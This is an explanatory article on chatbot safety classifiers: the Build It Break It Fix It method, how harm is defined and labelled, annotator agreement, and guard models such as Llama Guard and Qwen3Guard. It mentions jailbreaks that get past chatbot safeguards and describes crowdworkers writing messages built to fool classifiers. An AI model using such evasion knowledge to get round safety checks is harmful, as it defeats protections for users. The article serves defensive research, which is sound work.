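# Harmful-content classifiers for chatbots: the Build It Break It Fix It method and its successors

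## What a chatbot safety classifier does and where build-break-fix came from

A chatbot safety classifier is a model that labels each message in a conversation with a chatbot as safe or unsafe, or assigns it to a category of harm such as hate speech or self-harm. It is separate from the chatbot, which writes the replies. The developer decides in advance how the system handles each label. It can let the message through, replace it with a stock reply or hand the conversation to another model.

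Developers place classifiers at two points. An input classifier reads the user's message before the chatbot answers. If someone types "Write a nasty poem about my classmate's weight", an input classifier that covers bullying should flag the request. An output classifier reads the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. *Llama Guard*, a paper from Meta (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), gives an example where only an output classifier helps. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells them to go to the zoo and steal one. The question is harmless, so an input classifier should let it through, but an output classifier should flag the answer as help with a crime. Inan and colleagues treat classifying inputs and outputs as distinct tasks because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it.

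In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook AI Research proposed a way to train such classifiers to withstand hostile users. People write offensive messages that the current version lets through, and the researchers train the next version on those messages. They took the name and the idea from computer security.

### Why keep a separate classifier

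Developers also train the chatbot itself to refuse harmful requests, but they run a separate classifier mainly because that training doesn't always work. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a newer classifier, argues that external moderation is needed because models remain open to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, even after safety training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results on the company's own set of jailbreak attempts seeking help with cyberattacks. The Astra model refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

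If a classifier misses one in ten of the requests that the chatbot fails to refuse, fewer than 1% of harmful requests get past both. That assumed miss rate is probably too low, since a disguise that gets past the chatbot may well get past the classifier too. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes this general strategy, defence-in-depth, as a way to limit the impact of individual failures.

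A separate classifier is also easier to repair. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, note that developers can combine any improvement in the classifier with an existing chatbot. In a case from June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier within weeks. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

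Xu and colleagues acknowledged that using a separate safety classifier has drawbacks. Two models need more computing power than one and are harder to share and deploy, and anyone who downloads an open chatbot can remove the filter. They thought that in the long term the chatbot itself should be safe and understand when what it is saying is unsafe. Six years later, the large developers train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests and still use classifiers as well.

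### Measuring a classifier

A classifier can miss an unsafe message or flag a safe one, and the usual scores weigh those errors very differently. Take 1,000 invented messages, 100 of them unsafe:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All messages | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of this table.

- The base rate is the share of all messages that are unsafe: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
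- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe messages that the classifier wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Unsafe-class F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A program that flags every message has perfect recall but only 10% precision, so its F1 is 0.18.

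By contrast, plain accuracy (the share of messages labeled correctly) can make a useless classifier look nearly as good as a working one. The classifier in the table labels 935 of 1,000 messages correctly, or 93.5%. A program that never flags anything scores 90%, even though it misses every harmful message.

The problem gets worse as unsafe messages become rarer. Suppose the base rate falls to 2%, and the same classifier still has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Of 1,000 messages, it now catches 16 of the 20 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 safe ones. Its accuracy is 94.7%, but the program that never flags anything scores 98%, so accuracy now ranks the useless program higher. Precision drops from 64% to about 25%, which means that about three in four flags are false alarms.

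About 90% of the comments in Dinan and colleagues' first dataset were safe. Earlier work had reported weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the safe and unsafe classes in proportion to their size, so the safe class dominates. By that measure, a simple classifier that averages word vectors scored 94.8%, and a much larger one built on the language model BERT scored 96.7%. Their unsafe-class F1 scores were much further apart, at 71.4% and 83.4%. Dinan and colleagues therefore preferred unsafe-class F1.

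Unsafe-class F1 has its own weakness because it changes with the base rate. In the invented example, it falls from 0.71 to 0.38 when unsafe messages drop from 10% to 2% of the total. The 2019 researchers built their new test sets with nine safe messages for every offensive one, so their F1 scores apply to traffic that is 10% unsafe. The same classifier would score lower on a service where abuse is rarer.

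### Tay and the filters of its time

Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was meant to pick up habits of speech from the people who talked to it. Some of them tried to teach it abusive language, and Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours for racist, sexist and anti-Semitic tweets.

Microsoft said afterwards that before releasing Tay it had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested the bot. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* records that Tay had prepared responses for some sensitive topics, including the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Microsoft said it had not foreseen a coordinated effort to make the bot misbehave.

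Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, did not accept this as an excuse. They argued that software that learns from the public always has this kind of vulnerability, so its developers should expect bad behaviour and reduce the risk before release. They called taking Tay offline "reactive, not proactive", and thought Microsoft's staff should have monitored the bot closely enough on its first day that the public never saw the offensive tweets. As a safer design they pointed to Candid, a social media platform whose software was in effect a safety classifier, scoring people's posts and withholding those beyond a cut-off.

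Their argument relies on the fact that Tay kept learning after release. A chatbot that no longer changes avoids that danger, but strangers can still goad it. In the same year, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) argued more broadly in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* that users are likely to try to break any public language system for fun.

The obvious defence in 2016 was a word list. MIT Technology Review reported that after Tay's collapse, the AI commentator Azeem Azhar suggested Microsoft should have had the bot refuse to respond to words such as "Holocaust" or "genocide", or answer them with a canned comment. Such a filter needs little computation and is predictable, but it blocks history students as well as Holocaust deniers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the same failing in modern classifiers that rely too heavily on keywords and so block harmless questions that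 sound dangerous.

Word lists also miss most of the messages they are meant to catch. Xu and colleagues warned that a chatbot can compose an unsafe reply entirely from safe words, and people can do the same. Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write offensive messages with no filter to beat. Only 18.2% of the messages contained a term from a public list of obscenities, so the list would have had a recall of about 18% as a classifier. When crowdworkers wrote messages to get past a trained classifier, fewer than 3% contained a listed term.

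Trained classifiers were the better alternative, and by 2019 several research groups had published data for them. One group had labelled over 24,000 tweets, and another over 15,000 Facebook comments. The most important dataset for chatbots came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw had collected the comments to identify personal attacks, and the version the Facebook researchers used has roughly 150,000 of them, labelled as toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, hateful towards an identity, or none of these.

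A classifier trained on this material learns to recognize how rude Wikipedia editors write, which is useful up to a point. But the editors were not trying to deceive a classifier, and the data present each comment without the surrounding conversation. The classifier therefore misses replies that are cruel only as answers to the previous message.

### From a programming contest to a chatbot study

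Security researchers already had a procedure for finding weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) ran a contest at the University of Maryland that rewarded people for writing secure software, since existing security contests mostly rewarded attacking or patching it. Teams first spent about two weeks building software to a specification, such as a pair of programs that simulate a cash machine and its bank. Breakers then searched other teams' source code for defects and had to prove each one with a test case. Finally, the builders repaired their programs. If one repair fixed several failing tests, those tests counted as a single defect, and the builders lost points for it only once.

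The scoring encouraged breakers to look for serious and unusual flaws. A security failure was worth four times as many points as an ordinary bug, and teams that found the same defect had to split the points. For ordinary bugs, a test counted only if a reference program passed it and the target program failed. Automatic checks rejected 15,314 of the 24,796 tests that teams submitted in one contest in spring 2015. Over that year, 116 teams took part in three contests. Breakers who had also built a qualifying program were significantly better at finding security bugs.

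Ettinger and colleagues applied the format to language processing. They complained that researchers test language systems on data resembling the training data, where rare constructions hardly affect the score. In the main task of their 2017 workshop, builders supplied systems that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Breakers slightly altered a real sentence to make a minimal pair. For example, "I love this movie!" might become "I'm mad for this movie!", which is still praise but contains a word that a crude system treats as a sign of anger. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong.

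Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each of the six systems. The two breaker teams with the most varied, linguistically targeted changes scored 31 and 29 on the organisers' scale, while two teams that generated their sentences largely by machine scored 19 and 7. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result favours human breakers, at least against 2017 systems.

The workshop had no fixing phase and ended after builders ran their systems on the pairs and the organisers scored the results. It also had no equivalent of Maryland's reference program to determine the correct answers. Breakers supplied the answers to their own test sentences, and the organisers later found some of them questionable and recommended an outside check. Deciding the correct answer is even harder for offensive language, because people disagree far more about what is offensive than about whether a reviewer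 liked a film.

Dinan and colleagues made three changes. They used crowdworkers instead of the research teams as breakers. After each attack, they trained a new classifier on the messages that had got through. They then had crowdworkers attack the new version, and repeated this cycle of attack and retraining, called a round. Fixing had served largely to determine the score in the Maryland contest, but here it produced the next classifier, so the attacks were useful as training data as well as a test.

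The later work runs as follows:

- In 2020 Xu and colleagues had people goad chatbots into unsafe replies and trained classifiers on the conversations.
- In 2023 Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard, a guard model, meaning a safety classifier made from a language model.
- In 2025 the developers of Constitutional Classifiers, as *HaloGuard 1.0* recounts, used written safety rules to generate training data.
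- In January 2026 Anthropic, in *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both sides of an exchange.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology.

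## Deciding which messages count as harmful

In a friendly test conversation, Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot remarked, "I'm not much of a wine drinker. I'm more of a whiskey guy." A classifier trained partly on the 2019 build-break-fix data marked this as unsafe. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, who ran the test in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), thought the remark was clearly non-toxic. Whether the classifier made a mistake depends on the definition of harm. Researchers have used four kinds of definition: a single question about manners, an estimate of how many people would object, a list of harms, and a policy that each operator writes.

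### A question about manners

In 2019, Dinan and colleagues told their crowdworkers to treat a message as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They chose this wording to cover several kinds of unacceptable message without imposing their own definitions. They specified someone met online to imitate a public forum.

Anyone can answer the question without training, and it covers many kinds of harmful messages. Annotators sorted 100 of the offensive messages that crowdworkers had written without trying to fool a classifier. They labeled 60% as bullying, 16% as attacks on a protected group, 10% as violence and 8% as sexual content.

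Politeness is a poor guide to whether a message is dangerous, though. A polite explanation of how to steal a car insults nobody, and two sensible workers could disagree about whether it is "ok to send". The labels also don't record why a message is unsafe. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues guessed that their classifier had reacted to talk of alcohol with a stranger who might be under age. That would be a strict but defensible answer to the 2019 question, but a developer who sees only the label "unsafe" can't tell a strict answer from a mistake.

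### Counting the people who would object

For their Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) data, Xu and colleagues asked annotators to guess what share of the population would consider each chatbot reply unsafe. The options were nearly 0%, under 10%, under 50% and over 50%. An annotator would probably choose one of the two lowest options for the whiskey remark, since a few people object to alcohol on religious grounds or would worry about a child reading it.

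The bins keep information that a yes-or-no label loses, since which chatbot looks safer can depend on the cut-off. On the same 180 test conversations, annotators found more replies acceptable from the language model GPT-2 than from BlenderBot (59.4% against 55.0%), but they also expected most people to object to more of GPT-2's replies (16.7% against 12.2%). Each gap is about eight replies, which is too few to rank the two chatbots.

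A developer who keeps the bins can also set the cut-off well below a majority. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues describe a design rule called a value dam, which removes any option that even a small fraction of people strongly oppose. The BAD bins only partly support such a rule, because they record how many people would object but not how strongly. They are also guesses by English speakers in the United States, and people probably guess worst about groups they don't know. The classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on the data learned only two classes, safe and unsafe.

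### Lists of harms

A list of categories makes the reason for a label explicit. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran four rounds of attack and retraining on hate speech alone. They defined it as abuse that targets group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation, and divided it into five types:

- Derogation openly attacks or insults a group.
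- Animosity abuses a group in an implicit or subtle way.
- Threatening language expresses an intention to harm a group or its members, or encourages others to.
- Support for hateful entities glorifies or justifies hateful acts, organisations or people.
- Dehumanization treats people as less than human, for example as insects or rats.

The researchers gave annotators 29 identities to focus on and excluded some others, including men, white people and heterosexuals. An insult to men in general therefore counts as "not hate", though few people would send it to a stranger in a friendly chat. A developer who used only this definition would also let through personal insults that mention no group.

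Guard models cover more kinds of harm. Llama Guard has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues also wrote guidelines that define what counts as harmful in each category. The controlled-substances category covers statements that encourage or help people to produce, transfer or consume alcohol illegally. A remark about preferring whiskey does neither, so it counts as safe. The self-harm category is stricter. If someone hints at harming themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources counts as inappropriate, even if it is entirely supportive.

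Inan and colleagues said that no standard list existed and offered theirs as a sample. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has tried to supply a common one. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes ten weeks of work on the first version, during which the group interviewed 12 outside experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present version 1.0, with 12 hazards:

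- four kinds of crime: violent, non-violent, sex-related and the sexual exploitation of children
- indiscriminate weapons
- self-harm and suicide
- hate and defamation
- sexual content
- violations of privacy and of intellectual property
- specialized advice on health, law, finance or elections

A common list of harm categories makes it possible to compare systems. Without one, comparison is harder, as Inan and colleagues found when they tested Llama Guard against older tools. Google's Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, had no category for self-harm. Even lists with identical category names may differ on which messages count as harmful. The drawback of a common list is its uniformity. AILuminate applies one policy to every country and language, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it will have to expand to meet regional requirements and cultural differences.

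### Policies that the operator writes

Some messages are harmful only to certain users. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues mention a chatbot that read out a news story with the line "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which is fine for adults but not for small children. Whether a message counts as harmful can also depend on the chatbot's purpose. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) counts medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot as unsafe, but its rule does not cover bots trained for medicine.

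One response is to let each operator write the rules. The operator of a homework helper for ten-year-olds could forbid all talk of drinking, which would make the whiskey remark unsafe there. The same rule would make a distillery's chatbot almost unusable. Operators can already change Llama Guard's categories by editing its instructions.

Operators may also want a chatbot to avoid subjects that are not offensive in themselves. Xu and colleagues wanted theirs to avoid topics such as politics, religion, drugs and medical advice. Their safety classifier flagged fewer than 10% of test messages on these topics, so they trained a separate classifier for them.

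One drawback is that an operator writing a policy may overlook a harm, or drop a category because users complain about refusals. Scores also become harder to compare, since a classifier that does well under one company's policy may do badly under another's.

### How far annotators agree

Whatever the definition, people have to apply it, and raw agreement exaggerates how consistently they do so. Suppose two annotators each flag 10% of messages at random. They will agree on 82% of the messages by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The statistic kappa corrects for this:

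kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two annotators agree on 90% of messages, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of annotators, even if some skip items. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On both scales, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

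| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | Whether a hate label is correct, round 2 | alpha 0.815 |
| Vidgen and colleagues | The same, round 3 | alpha 0.55 |
| Vidgen and colleagues | The same, round 4 | alpha 0.52 |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether a BAD message is offensive | alpha 0.53 |
| Xu and colleagues | Which type of offence it contains | alpha 0.41 |
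| Sun and colleagues | Whether a reply offends the user | kappa 0.50 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether a reply expresses a biased opinion | kappa 0.36 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether a reply ignores a risk to the user | kappa 0.24 |

Values around 0.5 are normal in this field. Xu and colleagues compare theirs with an alpha of 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia.

The fall from 0.815 to 0.55 is more surprising, because Vidgen and colleagues used trained annotators and made their guidelines more detailed after each round. It probably happened because the material changed. In round 2, annotators wrote several batches of entries to a template, an identity followed by a negative attribute, which leaves little room for doubt. The researchers then banned templates and told annotators to model their entries on real hateful posts. Animosity, the subtle type of hate that tends to cause more disagreement,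 rose from 15% of hateful entries in round 2 to 24% in round 3 and 29% in round 4.

Disagreement over what counts as harmful is a problem for build-break-fix in general. Breakers look for borderline messages that the classifier may misjudge, and people disagree about some of these too. An apparently successful attack may therefore reflect only a difference of opinion, and training on it teaches the classifier one breaker's view. From round 2 onwards, Vidgen and colleagues guarded against this by having three to five other annotators check each newly written entry that had fooled the classifier. If at least two of them objected, an expert reviewed the entry.

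Sun and colleagues' figures come from DiaSafety, a dataset of replies that are harmless alone but harmful as an answer to what came before. Three crowdworkers judged each reply in these categories, and the majority vote set the label. They agreed least about replies that ignore a risk to the user's mental or physical health, with a kappa of 0.24. Nearly half of the final labels in that category are "unsafe". If the individual votes split the same way, two workers agreed on about 62% of the replies, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers planned another category, for opinions on sensitive topics, but collected no data for it because they found the definition too subjective.

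Annotators can also agree closely when they apply a poor definition. In a study by Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, three team members judged whether 75 chatbot replies affirmed an offensive statement, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.765. All three still found affirmation a poor test of whether a reply was appropriate. For example, a chatbot that responds to a hateful remark by saying it isn't sure what the user means hasn't affirmed the remark, but its reply may well be inappropriate.

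Agreement statistics can also hide a consistent bias, which matters more now that language models do much of the labelling. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' labels with crowd votes on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

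On a smaller sample, Haiku's toxicity ratings matched the crowd's labels better than those of Google's Gemma 3 did (kappa 0.31 against 0.26). But Haiku rated replies as more toxic the deeper they were in a thread, while the crowd and Gemma rated them as less toxic. Yue and Vance did not find the bias against "you" in chatbot dialogues, so it may be a bigger problem on forums.

### Majority labels and the people they outvote

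Some disagreement is plain error. Vidgen and colleagues threw out 385 entries from their first round as entirely incorrect. Other disagreement depends on who the annotators are. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that annotators tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language if they were more conservative or if their survey answers showed stronger racist beliefs.

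*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes studying such differences by fitting a separate, readable model to each annotator's decisions. The researchers applied this method to DICES, a dataset in which people from varied backgrounds rated the same chatbot conversations for safety. Demographic groups differed systematically in which aspects of safety they prioritized, and a majority vote would have hidden these differences.

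If 7 of 70 raters object to a joke, the majority label is "safe", even if those seven are the only raters from the group that the joke mocks. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that their own test set may have missed offence to minorities because they included examples only when several people agreed on the label.

The case for a single standard is that a classifier must either stop a message or let it through, and users can fairly ask which rule stopped theirs. A single rule also lets staff review decisions, researchers compare classifiers and breakers tell when they have succeeded. Majority votes filter out careless labels, but they depend on whom the researchers hired, and another group might have voted differently.

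*Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Polish that was trained on the share of annotators who chose each category. If 70% of them called a text hateful, its target for that category is 0.7. The developers declined to report agreement statistics, arguing that these assume a single correct label. This is consistent with their training method, but it deprives readers of a useful check, because annotators may disagree when instructions are unclear as well as when their opinions differ.

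The developers still needed yes-or-no answers for testing. They counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of annotators had chosen that category, but they counted the classifier as flagging the text if it gave a score of 0.5 or higher. So if 55% of annotators call a text hateful and the classifier predicts exactly 0.55, the test records a false alarm.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) also preserves disagreement, but between models. Its developers had three guard models label each message, found that they often disagreed, and sorted messages into five levels instead of taking a majority vote. The safe and unsafe levels at either end contain messages on which all three models agreed, and the three levels in between contain the rest. This method is cheap, but disagreement among models may not reflect disagreement among people, because models can share a bias and agree on the wrong label.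 For example, all seven language models that Yue and Vance tested flagged "you" too often.

Keeping the votes postpones the choice of a cut-off, which is useful where several standards are legitimate. One operator can block messages that a tenth of people object to, and another only those that most people object to. This works for insults, jokes and talk of whiskey, but much less well for dangerous advice. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues point out that offensiveness can vary with the audience, but bad advice in an emergency often does measurable physical harm. Crowdworkers' agreement on replies that ignore such risks is low (a kappa of only 0.24), so it makes sense to ask clinicians.

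## Building the first version: training data and model

After defining harm, a developer builds a first classifier for breakers to attack. The developer has to choose the training messages and the kind of model. In 2019 the Facebook researchers trained a fairly small text classifier on Wikipedia comments. Some developers now further train existing large language models on more than a million messages, many of them generated by other models.

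### The 2019 baseline

Dinan and colleagues merged the six kinds of toxic Wikipedia comment into a single offensive class. They used 80% of the comments for training, 10% for tuning settings (the validation set) and 10% for testing.

Their model was BERT-base, which had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. It has 12 layers, and each one updates a list of 768 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) in light of the other tokens. BERT also places a special marker at the start of the input. The researchers added a linear layer that reads only the marker's final list of numbers, *h*. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

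z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant called the bias, and *p* is the estimated probability that the message is offensive.

Training adjusts these values and all of BERT's own to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p) for an offensive message and −ln(1 − p) for a safe one. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. For example, an offensive message adds 0.11 if the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being offensive, but 2.30 if the model gives it 0.1.

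The loss counts every message equally, and nine in ten are safe, so the model with the lowest loss may not have the best unsafe-class F1. When Dinan and colleagues trained later versions of the classifier, they adjusted the bias on the validation set as a final step. Raising the bias by 1 moves a message from a probability of 0.40 to 0.64. Every other message moves up too and their order stays the same, so more of them pass 0.5, just as more would pass a lower threshold.

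On Wikipedia comments, BERT's unsafe-class F1 was 83.4%, compared with 71.4% for fastText, the simpler classifier, which averages word vectors. One likely reason for the gap is that averaging discards word order. FastText gives "You are not an idiot, he is" and "he is not an idiot, you are" the same score because they contain the same words, while BERT can distinguish them.

The classifier that scored 83.4% on Wikipedia comments scored only 68.1% on the standard data, the offensive messages that crowdworkers wrote without trying to fool a model. Dinan and colleagues then added 2,400 of these messages to the training data, with nine safe chat messages for each. This fairly small addition raised the F1 on the standard data to 88.0% and lowered the score on Wikipedia comments by about one point.

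### More text, with and without labels

Labelled messages are expensive, so in 2020 Xu and colleagues tried two ways of using unlabelled conversation, which is plentiful. The first was pre-training. They trained a model to predict hidden words in Reddit discussions, then trained it on the same labelled sources as the 2019 classifier. The second was self-labelling. They used their best classifier to label more text from Reddit and from a set of crowdworkers' conversations, then trained on those labels as well as the human ones.

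| Classifier | Parameters | F1, Wikipedia | F1, standard data | F1, BBF data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, BERT | 218 million | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |
| 2020, Reddit pre-training | 256 million | 85.0 | 90.7 | 80.4 |
| 2020, larger model | 622 million | 84.8 | 95.1 | 85.9 |
| 2020, larger model with self-labelling | 622 million | 83.1 | 94.8 | 80.0 |

(Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training.)

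The classifier pre-trained on Reddit did better on all three tests, and by almost 13 points on the BBF data. Xu and colleagues call the pre-training the likely cause. This is plausible because people on Reddit argue, joke and insult each other much as chatbot users do. But the new model was also slightly larger, and it wasn't compared with a model of the same design that lacked the Reddit pre-training, so it is uncertain how much the pre-training helped.

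Self-labelling lowered the score on BBF data by about six points and raised it only on the BAD conversations, from 60.7% to 61.5%. One likely reason is that a classifier trained on an earlier classifier's labels also learns its mistakes. Breakers wrote the BBF messages to exploit such mistakes, so adding more of that classifier's labels may have reinforced them.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

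All these classifiers learned the definition of harm indirectly, from examples that people labelled. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is never given the safety policy itself. A developer who wants to change the policy must therefore relabel data and retrain the classifier.

Llama Guard's design puts the policy in the input. Inan and colleagues started from Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, in its smallest size of 7 billion parameters. For each decision, the model receives a prompt with four parts:

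- an instruction to check either the user's messages or the bot's
- a numbered list of harm categories, with descriptions of what is and isn't allowed
- the conversation
- the required format of the answer

The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the answer is "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on the second. Each of the two words is a single token, and a language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. The probability of "unsafe" as the first token is therefore the classifier's score, which a developer can compare with any threshold. To get a score for one category, the developer includes only that category in the list given to the model.

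The same model screens messages from users and bots, and only the wording of the instruction changes. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a developer using the current version to screen a user's message must leave the bot's reply out of the prompt. To screen the reply, the developer includes both messages, because the user's message supplies context.

Inan and colleagues built a small training set from the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. They used another Llama model to generate a reply to each message, and some replies complied while others refused. Meta's in-house red team, whose usual job is to attack models, then labelled all 13,997 message-reply pairs. The team put 3,915 user messages under criminal planning but only 89 under self-harm. Inan and colleagues used three quarters of the pairs for training and the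 rest for testing.

A model trained on one fixed list of categories could memorize it. To make Llama Guard read the list, the researchers varied it from example to example. They shuffled the category numbers and removed random categories that the message didn't violate. In other examples, they removed every category the message did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". For example, a request for help with a burglary is "safe" if the list covers only sexual content.

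They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, user messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, bot replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
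| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The first two rows favour Llama Guard, because the same team labelled its training and test data under the same policy. Its rivals had no category for illegal weapons, for example, and scored under 0.1 on it. ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot, is a fairer test because none of the three systems was trained on it. Llama Guard still came first, but by a much smaller margin.

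Changing the prompt helped a little. On OpenAI's moderation set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, above the score of OpenAI's own service. Further training helped more when the new policy was very different. After training on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard did about as well as a plain Llama 2 trained on all of it.

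Meta has since released Llama Guard 3 in sizes from 1 billion to 11 billion parameters, the largest of which also handles images. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and replaces all but the smallest of these, which Meta still recommends for phones and other small devices. Llama Guard 4 processes text and images together and runs on a single graphics processor (GPU). Its 14 categories closely follow MLCommons' 12 hazards, with a separate category for elections and a new one for attempts to abuse tools that run code. NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025) gives its release date as 29 April 2025 and describes it as a cut-down version of Llama 4 Scout, a larger general-purpose model.

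It isn't clear that Llama Guard 4 is better than Llama Guard 3. On Meta's in-house test of English replies, NVIDIA lists Llama Guard 4's recall as 69% and its false-positive rate as 11%, which are four points higher and three points lower than Llama Guard 3's. But in Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Llama Guard 3 does better on public benchmarks, with an average F1 of 79.4% on user messages and 70.7% on replies, against 75.9% and 67.5% for Llama Guard 4. Those benchmarks follow other organisations' policies, so they partly measure how well Meta's definition of harm matches theirs.

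### Training on synthetic messages

Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a guard model with a fixed list of categories. It comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects. A second variant checks replies while the chatbot is still writing them. Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples, about 85 times as many as Inan and colleagues had, and used language models for much of the work of preparing the data.

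Models wrote new prompts for each category from a few samples and lists of keywords. To stop the classifier from treating harmless words as warning signs, the developers paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Chatbots with safety training rarely produce harmful replies, so the developers generated those replies with models that had no such training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. The resulting labels had an F1 score above 0.9 when compared with a small set of human labels.

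Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for messages that some policies would allow and others wouldn't. To find them, the developers split the data in half. On each half they trained one strict and one lenient classifier by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples. They then ran both classifiers on the other half and labeled a message controversial if the two disagreed. An operator can treat these messages as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

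The better mode depends on the benchmark. On Aegis, which defines harm broadly, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it has 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0% on seven sets of user prompts uses the better mode for each set. An operator has to choose a mode without having the correct labels, and either mode alone averages about 86%.

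HaloGuard extends the pairing of safe and unsafe prompts to its whole dataset. Its developers began with a written set of rules, an idea they took from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and divided it into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they generated harmful and harmless requests on the same topic with much the same vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson and a question from a student of fire investigation might both mention accelerants and ignition points. The classifier therefore has to learn to separate them by purpose instead of wording. Of the 1.26 million records, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful category, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests.

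*HaloGuard 1.0* also describes how synthetic data misled an early version of the classifier. The developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the classifier learned that non-Latin script was a sign of danger and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". They fixed this by translating both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair.

The finished models average 90.9% (0.8 billion parameters) and 92.1% (4 billion) on the same seven sets. They screen users' messages but not the chatbot's replies. The paper gives two false-positive rates for the larger model, 3.5% in the abstract and 4.7% in the results, so it's unclear whether that model raises fewer false alarms than the smaller one, whose rate is 4.3%.

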